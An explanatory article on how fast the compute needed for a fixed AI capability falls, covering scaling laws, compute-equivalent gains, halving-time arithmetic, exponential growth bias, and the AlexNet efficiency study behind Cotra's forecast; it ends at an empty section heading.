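# How fast the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls, and whether the fall is exponential

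## What it means to need less compute for the same capability

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability. It comes from better algorithms, such as a new network design or training procedure, and most measurements also include gains from better training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic progress, which gives more performance per operation, from hardware progress, which gives more operations per dollar. Forecasters usually state algorithmic progress as a rate, often as a halving time, which is the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. Most of the measurements concern language models, which learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

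### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns probabilities to each next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs for the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so one prediction by a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore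 takes

C ≈ 6ND

operations. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured on text that was not in the training data. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information, and it can be read as a number of equally likely options. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 and a loss of 1.10. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each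 has a perplexity of about 1.9 and a loss of 0.64, because most of the text is the word it rated most likely.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

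E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

With a fixed budget C, a developer has to trade one penalty against the other, since a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The best compromise lets N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Put those back into the formula and both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, which leaves

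L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is a new constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so that large multiplications of compute buy modest reductions in loss. If γ is 0.15, for example, halving the part of the loss above E takes about a hundred times as much compute.

### How an improvement moves the curve

A scaling law describes how capability rises with training compute for one recipe, meaning a particular architecture, training procedure and body of data. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances multiply compute by equal factors, this relationship is a rising curve. A better recipe reaches every capability on the curve with less compute, so the curve moves to the left. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch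 AI, explains algorithmic progress with this picture. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves gives the factor by which the compute requirement has fallen, which is the new recipe's efficiency relative to the old one.

Researchers measure the effect of a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method's result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Researchers measure the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new result. The gain is C′/C.

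As an example with invented numbers, suppose the old method's loss is L = 1.7 + 0.5/(C/10²²)^0.15, where C is compute in FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, its loss is 2.20, while the new method's is 2.15. The old method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.15, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2.

Raw differences in loss are misleading without this conversion because the same reduction can correspond to different multiples of compute at different points on a curve. On the same invented curve, the old method's loss at 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1.95, and lowering it by the same 0.05 would take the old method about 4.4 times the compute. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same logic to data. It fits a curve for a fixed reference method, then converts each result into the number of examples that method would have needed to match it.

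A new method may also use more compute per token, which has to be counted when calculating the gain. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a change to the transformer that adds a second pass during training. The ordinary model needed 1.38 times as many tokens to match the modified model's loss, but the second pass raised training compute per token to 1.253 times the ordinary amount. The net compute gain was therefore a factor of 1.38/1.253, or about 1.10.

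Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the training method's efficiency relative to a reference method or date. If a developer uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP with a method that needs a quarter as much compute as the reference, the effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reference method would need that much to produce an equally capable model.

Both quantities depend on how the old method would perform at C′. Often nobody has trained it there, so the researcher has to extend its curve past the last data point. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for this kind of extrapolation and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. Using a single factor also assumes that the two curves are parallel. Some improvements reduce the compute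 needed by a larger factor at larger scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

### Fixed capability, by which yardstick?

"The same capability" is undefined until someone chooses how to measure it. Loss or perplexity on a chosen text is the easiest measure to compute and the smoothest. However, *N-gram Language Models* points out that perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same token vocabulary, and that a lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but does not guarantee it.

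Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a score, come closer to measuring what people want from a model, but each one can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. Weak models of quite different ability can all score zero on a hard mathematics benchmark, and strong ones can all get nearly full marks on an easy one. Top scores on most benchmarks now rise from near zero to nearly full marks within months or a few years, which is too short to show a long trend.

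An index that combines many benchmarks can compare an early model with a recent one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models tested on several benchmarks link the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such an index from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI system one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty, and it rises with capability along an S-shaped curve. The method assumes that one number can represent capability, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than their number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

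The answer depends heavily on which capability is measured. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an OpenAI model given further training on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Measured by how well it followed instructions, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900. On some other language benchmarks the gain was more than 130, and on many there was none. This case is extreme because the technique had one narrow purpose, but estimates for the whole field have the same problem. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran the same analysis on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning and on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The compute requirement had fallen further for mathematics, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on it. If developers focus on what benchmarks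 cover, a rate measured on benchmarks will overstate progress on everything else.

### Training costs, capability and running costs

A fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is easy to confuse with a rise in the capability reached at a fixed amount of training compute. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the first is the horizontal distance between the curves for the old and new methods, and the second is the vertical distance. Converting between them requires the slope of the curve. If a new method adds 5 points on some index at unchanged compute, and ten times the compute would have added 10 points under the old method, then the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.2. If ten times the compute would have added only 5 points, the factor is 10. A given improvement in capability therefore implies a larger saving in compute when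 the curve is flatter, and an error in the slope produces an error in the estimated rate at which the compute requirement falls.

The other neighbouring trend is the fall in the compute needed to run a finished model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) puts this at about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so the total depends on the model's size and the length of its answers, not on its training compute. Chinchilla shows how the trends get mixed up. It used about the same training compute as its developers' earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, which is higher capability at fixed training compute, and it also needed about a quarter as much compute per token to run.

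Training compute and the compute needed per answer can also move in opposite directions. A developer who expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than the scaling law recommends, using extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each later answer. Conversely, Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the best. Its compute-equivalent gain was more than 26 with almost no extra training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

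*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked what users paid to reach a given benchmark score with models that were already trained. Those prices reflect cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers as well as better algorithms, so falling prices are poor evidence about training compute.

### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers count better training data as algorithmic progress because of how they measure that progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used four facts about each model: its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. None of these measures the quality of the text. If a newer model beats an older one with the same number of parameters and training tokens, cleaner text and a better architecture explain the result equally well, and the method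 attributes both to the passage of time. In practice, algorithmic progress means any improvement that the amount of compute doesn't explain.

Data did change a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares OpenWebText, a collection from 2019, with collections from 2025. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collections start from scrapes of the whole web, and a trained classifier picks out the text most likely to improve a model. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that such work accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, and that the name misleads people about where the gains come from. His objection to the name is reasonable, but the source of the saving doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how much compute a capability will require,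 as long as the saving continues.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, distorts the usual count of training compute. The count covers only the small model, so the reduction looks enormous, even though the compute used to train the larger model, or teacher, was also necessary. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. As Ho's essay for Epoch AI observes, distillation also gives no access to capabilities beyond those of the largest existing models. It therefore shifts only the lower part of the curve to the left.

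### What forecasters do with the rate

Some proposals for regulating AI apply to any training run above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, because a dangerous capability that once required a run above it will later require less compute than the threshold.

Forecasters mostly use the rate to calculate growth in effective compute, which is growth in actual training compute times growth in efficiency. If developers use four times as much compute each year and the requirement for a fixed capability halves each year, effective compute grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still double annually. The calculation assumes a constant rate, by which forecasters normally mean that efficiency grows by the same factor in each period of the same length.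 Over long periods, the result is very sensitive to the rate. Halving the requirement every year for ten years multiplies efficiency by 1,024, while halving it every two years multiplies efficiency by only 32. Two forecasters who agreed on future training compute but assumed these different rates could therefore differ by a factor of 32 in the effective compute they expect after ten years.

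## Constant rate: equal amounts or equal factors

A "constant" or "steady" rate of decline can mean that the compute needed for a capability falls by the same amount in each period or by the same factor. Forecasters normally mean the same factor. Suppose the compute needed has halved over the past two years. If it falls by the same amount over the next two years, none will be needed. If it falls by the same factor, a quarter of the original amount will be needed.

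### Four kinds of curve

Let y be a quantity that changes over time t, and let y₀ be its value at the start. Linear change adds the same amount in each equal period:

y = y₀ + kt

Exponential change multiplies by the same factor g in each equal period:

y = y₀ · g^t

Under a power law, y is proportional to a fixed power of elapsed time:

y = a · t^p

If y follows a power law in time, so that y is proportional to t^p, doubling the elapsed time multiplies y by 2^p. This requires choosing a moment to count time from, such as the beginning of a research field. The scaling law is also a power law, with training compute instead of time.

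Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a definite date t*:

y = k/(t* − t)

No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before it gets there.

Doubling times are a convenient way to tell the four kinds of growth apart. If a quantity doubles in the first two years, every later doubling also takes two years under exponential growth. Under linear growth, the next two doublings take four and then eight years. Under hyperbolic growth, they take one year and then six months, and the quantity becomes infinite at year four. Under a power law that starts ten years before the first measurement, the first three doublings take 2, 2.4 and 2.9 years, which would look much like exponential growth in noisy data.

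For algorithmic progress, let C₀ be the compute that a capability needs today and T the halving time. The exponential model is

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/T)

Efficiency relative to today is C₀/C(t), which equals 2^(t/T). So when the compute needed falls exponentially, efficiency grows exponentially with the same T, and vice versa. Linear change in one, however, is not linear change in the other. If the compute needed falls linearly, efficiency grows hyperbolically, and if efficiency grows linearly, the compute needed falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. "Linear progress" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity is linear.

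### One halving, three forecasts

The table below shows three ways a compute requirement of 100 units could continue after halving in the first two years. Efficiency is in brackets.

| Year | Equal factors | Equal absolute savings | Equal additions to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (1) | 100 (1) | 100 (1) |
| 1 | 71 (1.4) | 75 (1.3) | 67 (1.5) |
| 2 | 50 (2) | 50 (2) | 50 (2) |
| 3 | 35 (2.8) | 25 (4) | 40 (2.5) |
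| 4 | 25 (4) | 0 (infinite) | 33 (3) |
| 6 | 12.5 (8) | impossible | 25 (4) |
| 8 | 6.3 (16) | impossible | 20 (5) |
| 10 | 3.1 (32) | impossible | 17 (6) |

All three agree at years zero and two, and at year one they differ by only a few units, which measurement error could easily hide. Two years of data would therefore be almost no help in choosing which one to extrapolate.

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves in the first two years. If it kept falling by equal amounts, it would reach zero at year four, which is impossible because training a model always takes some computation. Linear growth in efficiency is a more plausible alternative to exponential growth, because no such limit rules it out. After ten years, linear growth gives a sixfold gain in efficiency, while exponential growth gives a 32-fold gain. After twenty years, the gains are 11-fold and 1,024-fold.

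The equal-factors column also shows why people can describe one trend as speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. Efficiency rises by 1 between the first two years and by 16 between the last two. Over the same intervals, the compute saved drops from 50 units to about 3, while the factor stays at 2 throughout.

### Converting between ways of stating the rate

With T in years, efficiency grows by a factor of g = 2^(1/T) each year, so T = ln 2/ln g, or about 0.693/ln g. Each year, efficiency rises by 100 × (g − 1) percent and the compute needed falls by 100 × (1 − 1/g) percent.

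| Halving time | Efficiency multiplies each year by | Gain in efficiency per year | Fall in compute needed per year | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 | 41% | 29% | 5.7 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 68% | 41% | 13 |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% | 50% | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 183% | 65% | 181 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 900% | 90% | 100,000 |

The most common mistake in calculating an annual rate is to divide the total percentage fall by the number of years. A fall of 50 per cent over two years is about 29 per cent a year, not 25, because the second year's fall applies to a requirement that has already shrunk. Two successive falls of 25 per cent would leave 56 per cent of the original. Over ten years, halving every two years gives a 32-fold reduction, while falling 25 per cent a year gives an 18-fold reduction.

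The same rate of progress also gives different percentages depending on whether it is stated as a gain in efficiency or a fall in the compute needed. An efficiency gain of 41 per cent a year is equivalent to a 29 per cent annual fall in compute. Above a doubling of efficiency per year, the difference between the two percentages grows further, because the fall must stay below 100 per cent and the gain has no upper limit. Shortening the halving time from one year to 3.6 months raises the annual fall only from 50 to 90 per cent, but raises the annual gain from 100 to 900 per cent.

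The rule of 72, a popular shortcut, estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. It works well for interest rates. At 9 per cent a year, it correctly gives eight years. But it is inaccurate at the growth rates people discuss in AI. For a gain of 183 per cent a year, it gives under five months, when the true doubling time is eight months.

Some forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), not 5, and means a halving time of 7.2 months. Researchers who fit a statistical model may instead report the annual slope of a logarithm, which depends on the base. Efficiency that doubles every year has a slope of 0.69 in natural logarithms and 0.30 in base-ten logarithms.

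The ordinary mean of halving times from different periods can be the wrong average. Suppose the halving time is 8 months for one year and 24 months for the next. The compute requirement halves 1.5 times in the first year and 0.5 times in the second. That is two halvings in two years, so the average halving time is 12 months, whereas the ordinary mean of 8 and 24 is 16.

### How the wording misleads

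*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews a 2020 forecast of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It describes available compute as "increasing at a constant rate" and algorithmic progress as "constant and predictable". The essay gives yearly multiples elsewhere, so both phrases clearly refer to equal factors, but read alone they could also mean equal amounts.

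The essay also gives one estimate of algorithmic progress in two forms, as 3.0 times a year and as 200 per cent a year. These are equivalent, because a 200 per cent increase adds twice the original amount to the original. *The Off by 100% Bias* (Fisher and Mormann, 2022) reports six studies with 2,395 participants, and eleven supplementary studies, which found that consumers systematically underestimate percentage increases above 100 per cent. Many take "125% more" to mean "125% of", which is only 25 per cent more. Someone who read "200% a year" this way would think efficiency doubles annually and would expect a 32-fold gain after five years, when the correct figure is 243-fold.

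The essay puts Cotra's assumption at 30 per cent a year, which is a halving time of about 2.6 years. The two-year halving time often linked with the forecast would be 41 per cent a year.

"Linear" is the most confusing term, because people use it for any straight line on a chart. On ordinary axes, a straight line means equal amounts. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time, it means equal factors, so the trend is exponential. If both axes are logarithmic, it means a power law. A straight line over time on a capability index is a separate case, because the index does not measure compute. "Linear on a log scale" is accurate, but people tend to shorten it to "linear" when they repeat it.

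### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate how far an exponential trend will go, even when they know it is exponential. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first values of a rising series and asked them to estimate a later one intuitively. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

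Wagenaar and Sagaria also fitted a formula to the errors, and Timmers and Wagenaar restate it in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extrapolate as though the factor were α · e^(βb). An unbiased person would have α and β both equal to 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975 should reach about 22,000 in 1980, but with β at 0.20 and α at 1, the formula gives about 400. With the same values, a person would predict a doubling in efficiency when the true gain was 32-fold.

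Showing people more of the series does not correct this (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*).

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as a case of flawed research. Experiments that ask people to continue a series are also hard to interpret in general, since a participant may answer low because they reasonably doubt that the growth will last, not because they made an arithmetical error. Similarly, someone who expects less than a 32-fold gain in AI over ten years may understand exponentials but expect progress to slow.

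McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, avoided the problem by telling 99 undergraduates the interest rate and asking what regular monthly deposits would grow to. For $400 a month at 10 per cent a year, students with calculators gave median answers of $52,800 after ten years, $105,600 after twenty, $158,400 after thirty and $211,200 after forty, an increase of exactly $52,800 each decade. The forty-year answer is about $2.2 million too low. Students who had to guess without calculators did about equally badly, so the errors came from choosing the wrong calculation.

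In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household borrowing, using a 1983 survey with data on 4,103 American households. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, guess the total they would repay, and then say what interest rate that total implied. A person who guessed $1,200 might answer 20 per cent. The true rate is about 35 per cent, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the beginning. Over 98 per cent of respondents gave too low a rate, and the median error was 25 percentage points. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they found that households with a larger bias borrow more and save less.

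McKenzie and Liersch object that people could get the survey questions wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks each month, which is a different mistake from failing to appreciate compound growth. Their own experiment is clearer evidence that people misjudge exponentials.

### Do halving times help?

A growth rate and a doubling time carry the same information. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele tested which one people understand better. Their participants, in March 2020, were 459 students at Swiss universities, none in a scientific or technical field. All of them read about a country with 974 infections. Some read that cases would grow by 26 per cent a day, or by 9 per cent with protective measures. Others read that cases would double every 3 days, or every 8 days with the measures. In each group, some students estimated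 the number of cases after 30 days and others estimated the time until there were a million cases. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

The table gives the median answer, with the share of students who erred in the direction of the bias in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | Told growth rates | Told doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
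| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days until 1,000,000 cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days until 1,000,000 cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Giving students doubling times instead of daily percentage rates made their estimates much better. For fast growth, the median estimate rose from 15,000 to 256,000, though two-thirds of the students still guessed too low. A likely reason for the improvement is that people can work out in their heads that doubling every three days means ten doublings in 30 days, or a factor of about a thousand, but can't easily do the same with 26 per cent a day.

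Asking about time helped even more. When students estimated how long the disease would take to reach a million cases, the median estimate was right or nearly right in both versions. AI forecasters can also ask how long a change will take. If a capability needs 100 times more compute than a developer can afford on a fixed budget, the requirement has to halve about 6.6 times. That takes about 13 years if the halving time is two years, and about four and a half years if it is eight months.

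Comparing two growth rates was the hardest task. In a second analysis of the data, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) compared each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between that student's own two forecasts. Many estimates were even lower than the students' own forecasts implied. A dispute over whether the halving time is eight months or two years involves the same kind of comparison, so even people who understand each rate separately may not see how much difference the answer makes. Being aware of the bias doesn't seem to protect people much either, since over 80 per cent of the students believed that most other participants had guessed too low.

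The direction of the series also matters. Timmers and Wagenaar repeated the 1975 task with falling numbers, using 35 students at Utrecht. The best quarter of those who predicted a later value were about right, and the median student's β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute this to the narrow range of possible answers, since a falling series starts with its large numbers and can only fall as far as zero. The compute needed for a fixed capability also falls, so stating progress as a halving time for compute has two advantages over stating it as a percentage gain in efficiency, at least for readers like these students.

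Logarithmic charts can help too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) had 122 people forecast epidemic curves. Their predictions were close to the target with a logarithmic scale, and they underestimated most with an ordinary scale late in the epidemic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately. This is presumably why the logarithmic scale works.

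All these participants relied mostly on intuition, whereas a forecaster with a spreadsheet will multiply correctly. The bias still matters when readers judge whether the forecast is plausible, but it isn't evidence that a given trend is exponential. Schonger and Sele warn against believing that growth must be either linear or exponential, or that exponential growth is always fast. For example, a compute requirement that halves every fifty years falls exponentially, though slowly. A requirement can also drop tenfold in a year and then stop falling, which is fast at first but not exponential.

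### What the exponential model assumes

If improvements have compute-equivalent gains m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, and each gain is independent of the others, the total efficiency gain is the product m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. A forecaster needs four assumptions to get from this product to a fixed halving time that holds for the whole field and for years ahead.

1. Savings multiply. Two methods that each halve the compute needed must together cut it to a quarter. If both work by removing the same waste, a developer who already uses one will gain little from the other, and multiplying their separate gains will overstate the total.

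2. The size of a saving does not depend on scale. A method that halves the compute for a small training run must also halve it for a very large one. Suppose instead that it saves a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 8 at 10²⁴. The requirement for a modest capability then halves once while the requirement for an advanced one halves three times, and no single halving time describes both.

3. Savings keep arriving at a steady proportional pace. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10 per cent, halving the requirement takes about seven of them, so a two-year halving time needs between three and four a year, every year. Fewer but larger improvements would do equally well, as long as their combined factor stays the same. If such improvements become harder to find and nothing makes up for it, halving times lengthen, as they do under a power law. If better AI speeds up the research enough,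 they shorten, and the curve bends towards the hyperbolic one.

4. No limit is near. Some minimum of computation must remain for any capability, although nobody knows how much. Imagine that the minimum is 5 per cent of today's requirement and that only the part above it halves every two years. After ten years the requirement is about 8 per cent of today's, a 12.5-fold gain in place of the 32-fold one. After two years, however, it is 52.5 per cent where the pure exponential gives 50, so early measurements would give hardly any warning of the limit.

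## Where the two-year figure came from and how it fared

The two-year halving time comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), an influential forecast of when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That date depends partly on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra assumed the requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, starting from a study that had found a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers.

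### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In the OpenAI study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a network had to reach 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

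They trained public re-implementations of AlexNet and later networks from scratch and noted when each one first reached that level. For EfficientNet, the newest, they relied on its developers' figures. The compute used is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of epochs (passes through the whole collection). AlexNet took 90 epochs. GoogLeNet, from 2014, took only 8 but needed about 2.6 times as many operations per image, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet, from 2019, took 4 epochs and half as many operations per image as AlexNet, so it used 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

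The 44-fold gain depends partly on training choices. AlexNet was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. They made the rate fall smoothly instead of in steps, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

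The study also has some evidence on whether separate savings multiply, as the exponential model assumes. In an earlier experiment at a different accuracy level, batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut training compute 14-fold. Hernandez and Brown attribute at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain to sparsity, which means leaving out many of the connections in a network. Together these would multiply to a 60-fold gain, but ShuffleNet v2, a 2018 network that used both and a third improvement, was only 25 times as efficient as AlexNet.

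### Which curve fits the six points

Six networks, including AlexNet, set a record for the least compute when they appeared. The table compares the other five with three curves that all start at 1 and end at 44. For the power-law curve, time zero is ten years before AlexNet.

| Network | Years after AlexNet (approx.) | Measured efficiency | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
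| GoogLeNet | 2.3 | 4.3 | 15 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| MobileNet | 5 | 11 | 32 | 15 | 18 |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 5 | 21 | 32 | 15 | 18 |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 6 | 25 | 38 | 26 | 29 |
| EfficientNet | 7 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Efficiency had risen by a factor of 4.3 by the time of GoogLeNet. An exponential predicts a factor of about 3.5, and a straight line predicts about 15. The straight line is too high at every intermediate point, while the exponential is always within a factor of about 1.4 of the measured gain. If the compute required had fallen by the same absolute amount each year, it would still have been 68 per cent of AlexNet's when GoogLeNet came out, but it was already down to 23 per cent.

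AlexNet's long training run doesn't explain why GoogLeNet's efficiency is closer to an exponential than to a straight line. If AlexNet had trained for 62 epochs instead of 90, GoogLeNet's efficiency relative to it would have been about 3.0, compared with 3.1 on an exponential from 1 to 30 and 10.5 on a straight line.

The points are much less useful for distinguishing an exponential from a power law, which fits about as well. Over ten more years, the exponential would reach about 9,800 and the power law about 1,200. All the curves are set to pass through the first and last points, so only the other four test the fit. Two of those four are from the same year and differ by almost a factor of two.

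Cotra's report describes the six points as fitting "a power law curve" in which the compute requirement halves every 16 months. "Power law" is a slip, because a quantity that halves at fixed intervals falls exponentially.

### Rates in other fields

Hernandez and Brown found faster rates outside image classification. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier. A rerun of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 needed 5 times less compute after two months. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and come mostly from single research groups. Each of these comparisons involves only two systems, so none can show whether the fall is exponential.

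They also argue that their method misses what may be the largest gains, because it measures progress only after some system has reached a capability and so leaves out the breakthrough that made the capability feasible. They guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, a game-playing network from 2013, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at the same level. If they are right, the 44-fold figure could seriously underestimate progress in image classification over the period.

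In announcing the result, OpenAI declined to speculate on whether the trend would continue. The paper describes a hypothetical slowdown to a twofold gain every five years.

Older fields of computing offered longer records, including mixed integer programming, which searches for the best solution to planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On a set of 1,892 such problems, with hardware held fixed, commercial software's solving time halved every 13 months for about two decades. Hernandez and Brown note that the person who designed the benchmark and did the analysis was the head of Gurobi, a company that sells this software, so he had an incentive to find rapid progress.

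Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered this field and others, including chess, Go, physics simulations and programs that solve logic problems. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much playing strength doubling the hardware adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She considered these estimates optimistic, because fields with good measures and visible success are more likely to be studied.

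Cotra didn't examine Grace's work in detail, partly because most of it predates modern neural networks. She relied on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on her report. He read the results as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. If hardware doubles every 18 months and algorithmic gains are between half as large as hardware gains and equally large, the halving time is 18 to 36 months, which matches the upper part of his range.

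### Why Cotra chose slower rates

Cotra took the 16 months and Christiano's range as starting points and lengthened them, for three reasons.

The first was that image classification and integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers can work on directly. Progress on a vaguer goal should be slower. This is plausible in general, but it applies less well to the AlexNet figure, because researchers working on ImageNet were competing mostly for final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown point out that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's level of performance, and that tuning the later networks for it could only have increased the measured gain.

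Cotra's second reason was that nobody had trained a transformative model yet, so researchers could only try to reduce the compute it would need by improving other systems and hoping the improvements carried over.

The third was that such a model might need several partly independent skills, such as vision, language and motor control. The arithmetic supports this one. Suppose two skills each take half of the compute, and the requirement for one halves every year while the other halves every three years. After three years the total has fallen to 31 per cent of its starting level, which is an average halving time of about 1.8 years. From then on, the slow skill accounts for most of the remaining compute, and the overall halving time rises towards three years.

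None of these arguments establishes how large the adjustment should be. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

### Six halving times, each with a cap

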